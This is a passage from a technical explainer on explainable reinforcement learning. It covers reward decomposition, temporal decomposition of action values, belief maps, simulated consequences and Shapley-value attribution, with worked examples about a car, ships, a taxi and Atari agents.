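Positive differences are reasons for action a, and negative ones are reasons against it. At p = 0.06, the RDX for slowing over keeping speed is −0.446 for progress and +0.54 for collision. Slowing loses 0.446 in progress but avoids 0.54 in expected collision penalties, so it is worth 0.094 more overall. The value trace alone shows only the overall difference of 0.094.

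A chart with one bar per reward is harder to read when an agent has many rewards, such as the Dota 2 agent that Juozapaitis and colleagues mention, which has more than ten. They therefore define a shorter form, the minimal sufficient explanation (MSX), which has two lists. The positive list is the smallest set of reasons for the chosen action whose sum exceeds the sum of all the reasons against it. The negative list shows why every item on the positive list is needed. To find it, the researcher drops the smallest reason from the positive list, adds up the rest, and looks for the smallest set of negative reasons whose sum exceeds that total.

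With only progress and collision, the MSX contains both, so nothing gets shorter. Suppose the car has three more rewards, with these invented differences:

| Reward | Slow minus keep |
|---|---|
| Collision | +0.54 |
| Fuel | +0.05 |
| Speed limit | +0.01 |
| Progress | −0.446 |
| Comfort | −0.12 |

The reasons against slowing add up to 0.566. Collision alone doesn't outweigh them, but collision and fuel together come to 0.59, so these two form the positive list and the speed limit is left out. Without fuel, the positive list is worth 0.54. Progress alone doesn't exceed that, but progress and comfort together do, so both go on the negative list.

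In this example, the MSX is also sensitive to small estimation errors. If the difference for comfort were −0.09 instead of −0.12, the reasons against slowing would total 0.536, and collision alone would outweigh them. The MSX would then omit both fuel and comfort. An estimation error of 0.03 could therefore change which reasons a driver hears about, even though the car slows either way. The full RDX would barely change. It seems safer to show the bars whenever there are few enough to read, and to use the MSX for longer lists.

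Juozapaitis and colleagues got their most useful result from Lunar Lander, a game in which an agent fires three engines to land a spacecraft. The basic rewards are 100 for landing safely, −100 for crashing, and small penalties for using fuel. The game also includes shaping rewards, which guide learning by rewarding things such as getting closer to the pad and slowing down. When the agent fired its main engine near the pad, the MSX listed speed and distance from the pad as the reasons, although one would expect the main reason to be avoiding a crash. The rewards for landing and crashing hardly affected this choice or most of the others the researchers looked at. This could not be seen from the agent's score, because the agent landed safely and consistently.

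An RDX could also help explain why Doroudian and Taghavifar's car slowed at the intersection, if its designers trained separate values for collisions and for the CLIP bonus. If the bonus accounted for a large share of the estimated advantage of slowing down, it would be wrong to say that the car slowed simply to avoid an expected collision penalty.

Separate values can also reveal errors. In Lunar Lander, the hybrid architecture gave large positive values to rewards that could only be negative, such as the penalty for high speed. The researchers traced this to Adam, the algorithm that adjusted the network's weights. Early in training, it produced small positive values, which entered the training targets and grew. A total that mixes rewards and penalties can be positive or negative, so it would not have revealed the error.

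### Steering away from another ship

Ships are a harder case than the truck because the agent may have to avoid several vessels and chooses from a continuous range of rudder angles. In *Explainable AI for Ship Collision Avoidance*, Yoshioka and Hashimoto (2024) trained a DDPG-type actor-critic agent to steer a simulated ship 340 metres long towards a waypoint 46.3 kilometres ahead. Up to six other ships start on courses that would bring them close to this ship within 10 to 30 minutes. Every five seconds, the agent sets the rudder between 5° left and 5° right.

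The rewards favour different actions. The agent earns up to 0.2 per step for pointing at the waypoint, but it receives a penalty whenever another ship enters a zone extending about 2.2 kilometres ahead of its own ship and about half a kilometre behind. The penalty grows as the other ship gets further into the zone, and it is much larger while the danger is increasing, up to 1.5 per step. With a discount factor of 0.98, the agent's horizon is roughly 50 steps, or a little over four minutes. A penalty ten minutes away keeps about 9% of its weight.

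Yoshioka and Hashimoto built the critic from smaller networks that they call sub-task critics. One receives the position and direction of the waypoint. The other receives ten numbers about a single ship, such as its distance, its relative speed, and how close it would come if both ships sailed straight on. The agent runs this second network once for each ship nearby and adds everything up:

Q(s,a) = Q_wp(waypoint, a) + Σ Q_ca(ship i, a)

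To explain a turn, they calculate what they call the priority of each part, which is its value at the chosen rudder angle minus its value with the rudder straight:

priority = Q_part(a) − Q_part(0)

The published formula has the waypoint critic in both lines, apparently a misprint, since the priority of avoiding a ship needs the collision critic. The formula has the same form as an RDX in which the alternative is always to sail straight. That baseline is reasonable for this agent because its training slightly penalizes using the rudder, so it should keep straight when it has nothing to gain from a turn.

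In the encounter that the researchers analyse most closely, the ship turns right at 600 seconds, and the priority for collision avoidance rises. At 750 seconds it turns left, and the priority for the waypoint rises while the priority for collision avoidance falls. By the critic's estimates, then, the left turn brings the ship back towards its destination but slightly increases the danger. Someone watching the track could guess as much, but the priorities show that the critic's separate values fit that guess.

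Yoshioka and Hashimoto write that the action with the largest gain in value doesn't necessarily reflect the agent's actual intention. So they built a second index with an attention mechanism, a part of the actor that weights each nearby ship by how much it should influence the steering. The weights always add up to 1, so ships receive attention even when none is dangerous. In the same encounter, an overtaking ship received nearly all the attention after the risk of collision had passed. To correct for this, they multiplied each ship's attention weight by its value from the collision critic.

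They then compared the two indexes over time. Both rise at around 600 seconds, but their trends differ between 200 and 500 seconds. The researchers do not resolve this disagreement and say that experts should help evaluate the methods.

The indexes probably disagree partly because they measure different things. Priority is the difference in a ship's value between two rudder angles, while the attention index uses the value itself. If a ship ahead has a value of −2 whether the agent turns or sails straight, its priority is zero, but its attention index can be large. The ship is dangerous, yet the danger gives no reason to prefer the turn. Priority is therefore better for explaining why the agent turned, while the value itself is more useful for identifying which ships the critic rates as dangerous. The attention weight adds information about how the actor combined its inputs.

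Yoshioka's later poster, *説明可能な避航操船AIの開発* ("Development of an explainable collision-avoidance AI"), uses a difference in value instead of the level. It multiplies a ship's attention weight by the difference between that ship's value for the chosen action and its value for the worst action. In one example, the critic rates two ships as dangerous, one crossing from the right and one coming straight on, and the index attributes a right turn to the crossing ship. But the worst action is a doubtful baseline, for the same reason as in HIGHLIGHTS. Suppose a ship on the left has a value of −3 if the agent turns left and −0.2 if it sails straight. Sailing straight then counts as a gain of 2.8 for that ship, before the attention weight is applied, even though the agent only kept its course. With sailing straight as the baseline, the gain would be zero.

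The poster lists a review by qualified mariners as future work. The experiment was a simulation that measured neither trust nor human error, so it does not support the headline of Osaka Metropolitan University's announcement, *Explainable AI for ship navigation raises trust, decreases human error* (2025).

### Can the waypoint's value ignore the ships?

In reward decomposition, Juozapaitis and colleagues split the reward and let each part use the whole state. Yoshioka and Hashimoto instead split the state for the ship's critic and train the sum of its parts on the total reward. They count it as an advantage that no one has to design a reward for each part. But training only requires the sum to be right, so the waypoint critic need not predict waypoint rewards, and the collision critic need not predict collision penalties.

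Under a single policy, the true waypoint value depends on the other ships. If one is about to cross the agent's path, the agent will have to turn away and will receive less reward for its heading. Under the study's reward formula, five minutes at 30° off course reduces the discounted reward by about 0.86, compared with a maximum of about 10 for a ship that stays on course. The waypoint critic doesn't receive the crossing ship's position, so it must give the same value with and without that ship. The effect is smaller for the invented car, whose progress value for keeping speed is 1.9 with no risk of a crash and 1.846 at a 6% risk. A network that received only the car's own speed could not output both values.

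The total value must still account for the delay a detour causes. Only the collision critic receives the crossing ship's data, so training will probably include the delay in that critic's values. Its value for a ship would then combine expected penalties with expected delay, and a harmless ship that forces a long detour could look dangerous. One reward also depends directly on both the waypoint and the ships. The agent earns a small bonus for turning back towards the waypoint, but only when no ship is inside the zone, so the bonus can't be attributed to the waypoint or any one ship alone.

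Adding up separate values for each ship causes a related problem. When one ship approaches head-on and another sails parallel on the right, either would be easy to avoid alone, but the ship on the right blocks the turn that would avoid the one ahead. A critic that evaluates each ship separately can account for a right turn bringing the agent closer to the second ship, but not for how the second ship will limit the agent's later choices in avoiding the first.

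The agent still kept every ship out of its zone in the encounters Yoshioka and Hashimoto show, and an approximate total may be good enough for that. It is less clear whether each part of the critic's estimate matches its label. Researchers could check this in the simulator by starting many runs from the same moment, adding up the waypoint rewards and the penalties for each ship separately, and comparing those sums with the critic's outputs. They could also avoid most of the problem by training each part of the critic on its own reward, since the simulator already calculates a heading reward and a penalty for each ship. Each part would take the whole scene as input, and all of them would base their estimates of the future on the actor's next action.

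### Rewards without labels, and rewards that don't add up

Reward decomposition is still fairly rare. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts 31 works that explain actions through expected outcomes, and only ten of them do so through rewards. In one of its examples, a robot works alongside a person, and an RDX compares two speeds for the robot on each of four rewards. *SLAC* (2025), a method for training robots in the real world, also learns a separate action value for each reward, but to speed up learning rather than to explain actions. It links each value to only the parts of the action that affect that reward, such as the movement of the robot's base for a navigation reward. It estimates these links from data the robot collects by moving at random.

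Many agents are trained on a single reward that isn't divided into parts. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2019) observe in *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning* that earlier methods either needed prior knowledge of the environment to split the reward or split it without such knowledge and performed worse. Parts that a network finds by itself also have no labels, so someone has to work out what they represent before an explanation like "part 1 favoured braking" means anything to a passenger.

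Sometimes the labels can be recovered from the program that calculates the reward. In *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a language model reads that program, identifies meaningful components and rewrites the code to return each one separately. Other language models check the new code and help repair it. The researchers tested the system on an agent that controls two pumps to keep the water in two tanks at set levels. To produce explanations, the system runs a simulation forward and adds up each component's rewards, which requires neither new training nor value estimates from the agent. If the simulation is accurate, these totals show how much reward each component would bring, which can differ from what the agent's critic estimated when the agent acted. It would also be sensible to check that the new components add up to the original reward at every step, because a language model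 can give a component a convincing name and still get the arithmetic wrong.

Other rewards have clearly labelled components that aren't all added together. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025), which also splits values by time, requires the total reward to be a linear combination of its components. *DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from an autonomous-driving team at the carmaker Xiaomi, describes a driving agent trained in simulated traffic built from real driving logs. The agent receives penalties for collisions and for leaving the road, a bonus of 0.5 for reaching a goal, and a score for driving quality. That score multiplies six numbers between 0 and 1, which measure lane crossing, position in the lane, distance from the kerb, comfort, time to collision and speeding. Multiplying them prevents a comfortable ride from making up for a dangerous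 one, but it also means the score isn't a linear combination of the six numbers.

There is no natural way to divide a product among its factors. Suppose time to collision scores 0.5, comfort scores 0.9 and the other four factors each score a perfect 1. The product is 0.45, which is 0.55 short of a perfect score. Raising only the time-to-collision score to 1 would add 0.45, and raising only the comfort score to 1 would add 0.05. The agent gains the remaining 0.05 only if both scores improve, so it can't be attributed to either one alone.

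The agent's critic nevertheless has eight outputs, one for the penalties, one for the goal and one for each of the six measures. To train the last six, the researchers split the product among the measures by a fixed rule, in proportion to how far each falls short of 1. In the example, time to collision falls short by 0.5 and comfort by 0.1, so time to collision receives five-sixths of 0.45, or 0.375. When all six measures are perfect, the product is 1 and each receives a sixth, about 0.167. (The actual rewards are these numbers divided by 110, the number of steps in an episode.) The output for time to collision can therefore be higher when the car is following too closely than when it is driving perfectly, so anyone who read it as a safety value would get the explanation backwards.

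The eight parts add up exactly to the total reward, and all use the same policy and discount factor, so they pass every arithmetic test that the hybrid architecture fails. But *DriveZero* states that six of the critic's outputs "do not correspond to separately defined rewards". They give the critic a more structured training target. The outputs for the penalties and the goal keep their ordinary meaning, as does the sum of the other six.

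This critic estimates state values, so it can't directly compare two steering commands, but the system has an optional search that can. The search samples several possible first actions, simulates each for a few steps, and adds the simulated rewards to the critic's value of the final state. If one action scores higher than the agent's usual choice by a set margin, the car takes it instead. The simulated rewards and the final value both separate into penalties, goal and overall driving quality, so the search could output how much each contributed to the winning action's lead.

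## Which future outcomes does an action value stand for?

Reward decomposition shows which goal each part of an action value comes from, but not when the rewards are expected. At γ = 0.9, a collision part of −0.54 could stand for a 6% risk of a crash one second from now or a 15% risk ten seconds from now, and a passenger would probably want to know which. Temporal decomposition distinguishes these cases by splitting an action value according to the future time step at which each reward is expected.

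### Two kinds of time

The time axis of a value trace is confusing because it shows only when the agent made each estimate. Each estimate sums the rewards expected at later moments, and the trace doesn't show those moments. If the value of keeping speed drops at second 5 because of a possible crash, that crash could come at second 6 or second 15.

Splitting every estimate turns the trace into a table, with a row for each decision and a column for each number of steps ahead. A collision due at second 9 appears in the four-step column in the row for second 5 and in the three-step column in the row for second 6, so it forms a diagonal. If an outcome stays in the same column row after row, it never gets closer, so either the agent keeps putting it off or the estimates are wrong.

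### A separate output for each step

An ordinary DQN outputs one number per action. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, replace that number with a list of N + 1 numbers, a method they call Temporal Reward Decomposition (TRD). The first N are the expected rewards at the next N steps, already discounted, and the last covers everything after that:

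[ E[r₀], γE[r₁], …, γᴺ⁻¹E[rₙ₋₁], everything from step N on ] (with n = N)

The list adds up to Q(s,a), as the parts do in reward decomposition. The agent takes the action whose list has the highest total.

Their example is a drone that can fly down a route with four coins, worth 1 point each, or up a route with a treasure chest worth 4 points at the end. With γ = 0.95, the lists are:

| Route | Now | 1 step ahead | 2 | 3 | 4 | Total |
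|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down (coins) | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |
| Up (chest) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |

The lists show that the routes are very different, which can't be seen from their similar totals. Both routes yield 4 points before discounting, so the whole margin of 0.26 comes from delay. The drone would prefer the coins at any discount factor between 0 and 1. At 0.95, the chest would have to be worth more than 4.33 points to change the drone's choice.

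The training target for the list is the next state's list, shifted one place later. Suppose the drone flies down one step and collects nothing. A coin is now available immediately, so the next state's list is [1, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0]. The target starts with the reward the drone received, 0. Each later entry is 0.95 times the entry one place earlier in the next state's list, except the final entry, which is 0.95 times the sum of that list's last two entries. This gives [0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81], as in the table.

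Towers and colleagues first trained only the total, and the lists didn't converge to the right numbers. A wrong list such as [3.52, 0, 0, 0, 0] can also have the right total, so they instead compare each entry with its target. All entries also use the same next action, the one with the highest total, so they describe a single future. The hybrid reward architecture went wrong because its parts didn't all use the same next action.

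An agent that takes thousands of actions would need a very long list, so one entry can cover several steps. If steps are grouped in pairs, the coin route becomes [0.95, 1.76, 0.81] and the chest route becomes [0, 0, 3.26]. Similarly, thirty future steps can be listed as thirty entries or as six entries covering five steps each, but a grouped entry doesn't show which of its steps a reward is expected at.

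For the invented car behind the truck at p = 0.06, the lists are [1, 0.306] for keeping speed and [0.5, 0.9] for slowing. The explanation would then be "The car slowed because slowing loses 0.5 now and gains 0.594 a second later." This is more informative than a margin of 0.094, but it doesn't mention a crash. The second car, which slowed to avoid a queue, has exactly the same two lists. To tell the cars apart, we would have to split the values by reward as well as by time, which Towers and colleagues leave for future work.

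### Forty steps of Atari

To test TRD on larger problems, Towers and colleagues used published DQN agents for Breakout, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man as teachers for new networks with the extra outputs. Each new network trained for a million steps on its teacher's recorded experience and then for four million steps of its own play, with an extra training term that pulled its choices towards the teacher's. In one run with 25 predicted steps, the new agents scored 399 points in Breakout (387 for the teacher), 1,444 in Space Invaders (1,324) and 2,756 in Ms. Pac-Man (2,433). Training ran about 10% slower than for an ordinary DQN, at 248 steps per second instead of 274, partly because the teacher's network also had to run.

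The explained network is therefore a retrained copy. Its lists describe the values behind the agent's actions if the copy replaces the original in the game. If the original keeps playing, the lists come from a different network whose totals are only close to the original's, and close totals can stand for different expected futures, as with the drone's two routes.

The explanations come from agents that predict 40 steps ahead. In one Space Invaders scene, the agent's expected rewards peak every 8 to 9 steps. The first two peaks, 6 and 15 steps ahead, are sharp, while the third is spread over two steps and the fourth over about ten. In a Breakout scene, the peaks come roughly every 15 steps. Both intervals fit the games, where an agent can hit aliens or bricks only every so often. It also makes sense that the predicted timing is less precise further ahead.

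At the agents' discount factor of 0.99, a reward 40 steps away keeps 67% of its weight, so if an agent collected reward at a steady rate, about two-thirds of each action value would be in the last entry, which has no specific time step. The same would be true for the truck that Hoel and colleagues trained, and forty entries would cover only its next 40 seconds of driving.

Towers and colleagues read the height of each peak as the agent's confidence that it will score at that step. This works when the only possible rewards are 0 and 1, because an expected reward of 0.8 then means an 80% chance of scoring. For a car with many kinds of reward, an expected −0.5 at some future second could be a 5% chance of a −10 collision or a guaranteed penalty of −0.5. Even with rewards of 0 and 1, the expected rewards don't show how the outcome at one step depends on the outcome at another. Two neighbouring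 steps at 0.5 each could mean that the agent will score exactly once, or that it is equally likely to score twice or not at all.

A reader can also subtract one action's list from another's. In a scene from Seaquest, the submarine game, the difference between waiting and firing has one spike in each direction and then settles at zero. Firing now scores sooner, but an agent that waits will probably fire a moment later and score then. The choice therefore affects when the agent scores but has almost no effect on how many points it gets. A similar pair of spikes for a car would suggest that slowing only delays the progress reward, whereas a lasting gap would suggest that the car permanently loses something, such as a chance to overtake.

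### The chance of a named event

Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, make the split more general. They let the researcher choose any outcome that can be calculated from one step of the agent's experience, and define the expected future outcome h steps ahead as

O_h(s,a) = E[ outcome at step h, after taking a in s and then following the policy ]

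If the outcome is the reward, the sum of the O_h, weighted by γʰ, is Q(s,a). If the outcome is an event, scored 1 when it happens and 0 otherwise, O_h is the probability that it happens at step h. For the invented car, the probability of a collision one step ahead is 0.06 if it keeps its speed and 0 if it slows. An explanation could then read, "The car slowed because keeping speed carried a 6% chance of a collision one second later." For the car approaching a queue, that probability is 0 whether it keeps its speed or slows.

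Other researchers have also explained actions through probabilities. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* describes a memory-based method by Cruz, Dazeley and Vamplew that gives the probability of reaching a goal after a given action. A driving agent can also learn forecasts that people would recognise. Graves (2020), in *Learning predictive representations in autonomous driving to improve deep reinforcement learning*, trained networks to predict the angle of the road and how well centred a vehicle would be in its lane, over several time scales. The driving agent used these predictions as input, which made its steering smoother.

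The obvious way to learn O_h is to watch the agent and count what happens h steps after each action. But an agent that always slows in some situation provides no examples of keeping speed there, and a contrastive explanation needs both. Ruggeri and colleagues let the agent explore instead, and learn a series of values that stop after a fixed number of steps. The value over h steps has the target

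outcome + γQ_{h−1}(s′,a′)

where a′ is the action the explained policy would take in s′. Each value learns from the one that looks a step less far ahead, and none learns from itself, so the series avoids the tail-chasing of ordinary Q-learning. Subtracting neighbouring values then isolates a single step:

O_h = (Q_{h+1} − Q_h) / γʰ

When the car keeps its speed, its expected reward over one step is 1 and its discounted expected reward over two steps is 1.306. Dividing the difference, 0.306, by the discount factor of 0.9 gives an expected reward of 0.34 for the second step. The researchers prove that, for agents that store values in a table, this learning converges under much the same conditions as Q-learning.

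Their explanations stop after H steps and, unlike TRD, have no final entry for the rest. If every outcome lies between −1 and 1, the part left out is at most

γᴴ / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99 and H = 30, the omitted rewards after the first 30 steps can contribute as much as 74 to an action value whose maximum is 100. Reducing that limit to 5 would require including 299 steps. These are worst-case figures, and the omitted contribution is much smaller when episodes end early.

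### A taxi short of fuel

Ruggeri and colleagues tested the method on a taxi that picks up a passenger on a small grid and drives to a destination. The taxi receives a reward of 10 for picking up the passenger and 20 for dropping them off, with a penalty of 1 for each move and 100 for running out of fuel. Each move uses one unit of fuel, even when it fails because of traffic, which happens 10% of the time. The researchers trained the taxi for 500,000 steps, then trained a separate set of predictions for each of six events, such as refuelling and running out of fuel, over a horizon of 30 steps. Each set took five million training steps, ten times as many as the taxi.

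The two situations compared differ by a single unit of fuel. With 10 units, the taxi will most likely pick up its passenger after 4 or 5 steps and finish after 9 or 10. With 9 units, it will most likely refuel first, between steps 4 and 12, and pick up and drop off the passenger only after step 18. A single value for each situation would have shown that 10 units are better than 9, but the probabilities also show why: the taxi changes its plan. They also show that the taxi may refuel even with 10 units, because it turns towards the petrol station if it gets stuck early.

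In another comparison, the taxi's preferred action is to move south, which leads to a pickup at step 2 and a drop-off at step 7, but also to a roughly 50% chance of running out of fuel at step 6. That figure is plausible because the trip takes six moves, each with a 10% chance of delay. If one delay is enough to strand the taxi, the risk is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%. Moving east would send the taxi to refuel first, but the researchers found that this route had a comparable risk of running out and the trip was longer. The explanation "the taxi went south because that was the quickest way to deliver the passenger" would be accurate but would omit the roughly 50% chance of running out of fuel.

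Ruggeri and colleagues suggest using such results to adjust the penalty for running out of fuel, so that the taxi refuels even when it has 10 units. That could work in this case, but it would probably do little for the choice between south and east, where both routes are about equally risky.

The grid is small enough to calculate the true probabilities, so the researchers could check their predictions over the states of 10,000 episodes. They conclude that the explanations are reliable. The errors are small on average, with a mean squared error of at most about 0.0006, which corresponds to a typical error of two or three percentage points. But the worst error, depending on the event, ranged from 0.12 to 0.28 for actions the taxi chose and from about 0.2 to 0.78 for actions it rejected. A contrastive explanation always includes a rejected action, so in the worst state half of the comparison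 could be badly wrong. It would be sensible to show, next to any probability for an action, how often the agent had tried that action in similar states.

These predictions also come from outside the agent: the taxi did not use them to choose its action. They estimate what will happen if the taxi follows its policy. If the taxi's own action values were wrong, accurate event probabilities would describe the real consequences of its choice but might not reveal the error that led to it.

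### Why the value can't identify the path

TRD and the taxi predictions both require extra training. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, argue that there is no way around this, because a trained Q function doesn't contain the expected path. Their proof uses an agent that makes two choices, each between up and down, without discounting. The first choice earns nothing. The second pays as follows:

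| First choice | Then up | Then down |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 2 | 1 |
| Down | 1 | 2 |

Going up twice and going down twice both earn 2, so both first actions and the starting state have a value of 2. That value is the same whichever way the agent breaks the tie, so no method can determine from the value alone which of the two routes the agent will follow.

The example proves that the future can't be recovered from action values alone, but it doesn't rule out methods that add a model of the environment. A person who also knew where each action leads could look up the values at the next state and follow the route from there. After going up, for instance, they would see that going up again is worth 2 and going down is worth 1. In a world with chance events, they would also need the probabilities.

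Yau and colleagues have another reason to collect the information during training. They want to know which futures went into the agent's estimate, and those can differ from the futures that will actually follow. Their method keeps a map H(s,a) next to each action value. The map has one entry for every combination of state and action in the environment, and each entry is the expected number of future visits, with later visits discounted. It learns by the same rule as Q-learning, with a visit in place of the reward:

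H(s,a) ← H(s,a) + η [ 1(s,a) + γH(s′,a⁺) − H(s,a) ]

Here 1(s,a) is a map that is 1 at the current state and action and 0 everywhere else, and a⁺ is the action with the highest Q in the next state. Multiplying each entry by the reward for that state and action, then adding the products, gives Q(s,a).

The lucky car from the first worked example of Q-learning shows how this works. The true chance of a crash was 20%, but the car had only ever passed cleanly, and then it crashed once. Its map for keeping speed would change like this:

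| Stage of training | Keeping speed (reward 1) | Clear road (reward 1) | Crash (reward −10) | Action value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only clean passes | 1 | 0.90 | 0 | 1.90 |
| After one crash | 1 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| Long-run average | 1 | 0.72 | 0.18 | −0.08 |

The last column has the same values as before. The crash column contains the crash risk, which Q-learning never stored separately. Dividing 0.18 by the discount of 0.9 gives a risk of 20%. The first row also shows that the car mistakenly kept its speed because its training had never included a crash there. A perfect simulator would show the road's true crash rate of one run in five, but that wouldn't explain the car's choice.

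A short proof shows that the map and the value always agree. They agree at the start because both are zero. If they agree before an update, they also agree after it, because the update mixes the old map with a new one in the same proportions as Q-learning mixes the old value with its target. The supplement to *What Did You Think Would Happen?* extends the proof to double Q-learning, a variant that keeps two tables to reduce overestimation. The proof needs a reward that depends only on the state and action, so for blackjack the researchers added separate states for winning, drawing, losing and going bust.

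Yau and colleagues also found a real error like the lucky car's in blackjack, but in the opposite direction. They trained one agent well and another on a small, fixed set of stored experiences. With a hand of 7 against a dealer's 5, one more card can't take the player over 21, but the poorly trained agent's map gave more weight to going bust after a hit than the good agent's did. The researchers use this to explain why the weaker agent stops drawing cards too early. In a taxi game, the maps for moving east and moving south showed two different routes that they describe as equally good, though the estimated values were 7.71 and 7.08.

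They call these records belief maps and read the agent's intentions from them. But an expected outcome, such as the crash with its entry of 0.18, needn't be an intended one.

The maps quickly get large. The taxi game has 500 states and six actions, so each map has 3,000 entries, and the agent needs a separate map for each of its 3,000 action values. For the truck that Hoel and colleagues trained, dividing each of the 27 numbers in its state into just ten ranges would give 10²⁷ states. Yau and colleagues also tried a neural network that estimates the maps for a DQN, but the first step of the proof doesn't hold when the weights start at random, so a map can fail to match its action value. They accept that the method suits small problems best and suggest counting visits to meaningful concepts, such as a pinned piece in chess, instead of individual states.

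Researchers outside explainability had already moved from counting visits to states, as in Dayan's 1993 successor representation, to adding up each feature in a list, as in later "successor features" (*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, 2026). For a car, a list with collisions, near misses and seconds spent in a queue might be enough. The total reward would have to be a weighted sum of those features, the same restriction that limits reward decomposition.

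### Running the future forward

A simulator can show what follows an action without changing the agent. In *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018) start from the current state, let the policy choose an action, use a model of the environment to find the next state, and repeat. The model can be the simulator itself or one learned from data. Separate classifiers then translate the raw states into terms a person would use, such as "next to a trap", and mark each outcome as good or bad.

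When the environment involves chance, van der Waa and colleagues suggest following the most probable transition at each step. For the car behind the truck, that would be a serious mistake. At p = 0.2, the most probable result of keeping speed is a clean pass, worth 1.9, while slowing is worth 1.4. Slowing would look like an error because the simulation leaves out the one case in five that justifies it. Ruggeri and colleagues make the same criticism in general terms. Van der Waa and colleagues also mention the alternative of keeping the whole set of possible paths, which in practice means running many simulations. If each run has a 6% risk of a crash, 20 runs would contain no crash 29% of the time, and 50 runs would contain none about 5% of the time.

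Simulation has a clear advantage for questions about longer alternatives. Action values compare a single step, but a passenger who asks "Why didn't you stay at this speed until the truck was closer?" has several seconds in mind. Van der Waa and colleagues turn such a question into a second policy by adding a bonus to the agent's values:

Q_alternative(s,a) = Q(s,a) + Q_question(s,a)

The bonus favours the actions the person named and fades as the simulation moves away from the current state, so the agent gradually returns to its usual behaviour. The explanation lists the consequences that occur on the agent's own path but not on the alternative. In a survey of 82 people about a small grid puzzle, participants preferred explanations of the whole strategy to explanations of a single action. But the best next move in that puzzle was usually obvious, and the survey didn't test what people had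 understood.

*TalkToAgent*, the water-tank system by Kim and colleagues, splits its simulated rewards by time as well as by component. When a user asks about the agent's long-term aim, the system can therefore chart each tank's error over the following steps. In one case, the chart showed the agent mainly correcting the second tank at first and then both together. A user can also ask what would happen if the pumps ran at fixed settings for 200 seconds, if the agent acted more cautiously, or if a simple on-off controller replaced it. To simulate a more cautious agent, the system moves each pump setting only part of the way towards the agent's choice. For a new controller, a language model writes the code.

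Kim and colleagues tested whether the system could match 90 sample questions to the right type of explanation. The best version, which used GPT-4.1 and a few labelled examples, was right 97.5% of the time, and the smallest model, given no examples, was right 85%. These figures measure how well the system chooses a type of explanation. The researchers judged the written explanations from a handful of cases, so the accuracy of those explanations remains largely untested.

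For the car, a simulator could support a statement like this: "In 1,000 simulated runs, keeping speed for three more seconds led to 90 collisions, and slowing led to none." Most people would find that easier to understand than a list of discounted rewards, but its accuracy depends on the simulator. If the simulated truck brakes more gently than real trucks do, the collision count will be too low, and errors in a learned model build up with each step. Yau and colleagues point out that simulated futures can also differ from what an agent learned, for example because it trained in a different environment or from a biased set of experiences. A developer who has both a visit map and a simulator could compare them, and a large difference in the crash entry would be a good reason to check the training data.

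A model of the environment can also generate earlier states. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) trains one to do this and uses it to find a situation in which the agent would have chosen the action the person expected. In the car example, the explanation might be that the car would have kept its speed if the gap to the truck had been ten metres longer a second earlier.

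## Which parts of the scene change the values?

The explanation that a car would have kept its speed if the gap had been ten metres longer involves only one input, the gap. The network behind the decision may have dozens of inputs, or thousands if it processes an image, and a passenger may want to know which mattered most. Attribution methods give each input a number that measures its effect on one of the network's outputs. The number depends on how the method measures that effect and on whether the researcher applies the method to the value of one action, the margin between two actions, or the chosen action itself.

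### Gradients, altered inputs and Shapley values

The quickest method uses gradients, which software for training neural networks already calculates. A gradient is the rate at which an output changes when an input changes slightly. If the gradient of the margin in favour of slowing is −0.05 per metre of gap, one more metre lowers that margin by about 0.05. But a gradient describes the effect of small changes only. If the car is so close to the truck that a crash is equally certain at 19 metres and at 20, the gradient for the gap is zero, even though the short gap is the reason for the crash.

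Researchers can make larger changes by altering part of the input. They blur a patch of the image, delete a vehicle or replace a number, run the network again, and record how far the output moves. This is harder to interpret when inputs work together. Suppose the invented car's risk of collision, p, depends on the gap and on whether the truck is braking:

| Gap | Truck | p | Q(slow) − Q(keep) |
|---|---|---|---|
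| Long | Steady | 0.01 | −0.401 |
| Short | Steady | 0.03 | −0.203 |
| Long | Braking | 0.02 | −0.302 |
| Short | Braking | 0.20 | 1.48 |

The car slows only in the last row, where the margin is 1.881 higher than in the first. Starting from the last row, lengthening the gap lowers the margin by 1.782, and keeping the truck from braking lowers it by 1.683. These two drops total 3.465, almost twice the difference between the rows. Starting from the first row, shortening the gap alone raises the margin by only 0.198, and making the truck brake alone raises it by only 0.099.

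Shapley values, which come from game theory, resolve this by averaging over all the orders in which the inputs could change. If the gap shortens first, it adds 0.198 and the braking then adds 1.683. If the truck brakes first, that adds 0.099 and the gap then adds 1.782. The averages are:

Gap: (0.198 + 1.782) / 2 = 0.990

Braking: (1.683 + 0.099) / 2 = 0.891

These add up to 1.881, as they should. For n inputs, the general formula is

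φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C with i) − v(C) ]

where C is a set of inputs without i, |C| is its size, v(C) is the output when only those inputs are known, and the sum runs over every such set. With two inputs, each weight is one half.

Shapley values for a margin are the values for one action minus those for the other. Neither change alone would have made the car slow down. The four-row table shows this but the figures 0.990 and 0.891 do not, so the table would be worth printing next to them.

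The result also depends on which scene is used for comparison. If that scene is a short gap behind a steady truck, the braking accounts for the entire change of 1.683. Researchers usually represent an unknown input by averaging over the values it took in other states. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, point out that the popular software package SHAP treats the inputs as independent when it does this. For the truck that Hoel and colleagues trained, this could put a car in a left lane that doesn't exist. The truck's 27 inputs also form about 134 million sets, so the Shapley values would have to be estimated from a sample.

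### What changes every action's value

An attribution of Q(slow) will also highlight anything that lowers every action's value equally, such as heavier traffic ahead, even though this doesn't change the margin between actions.

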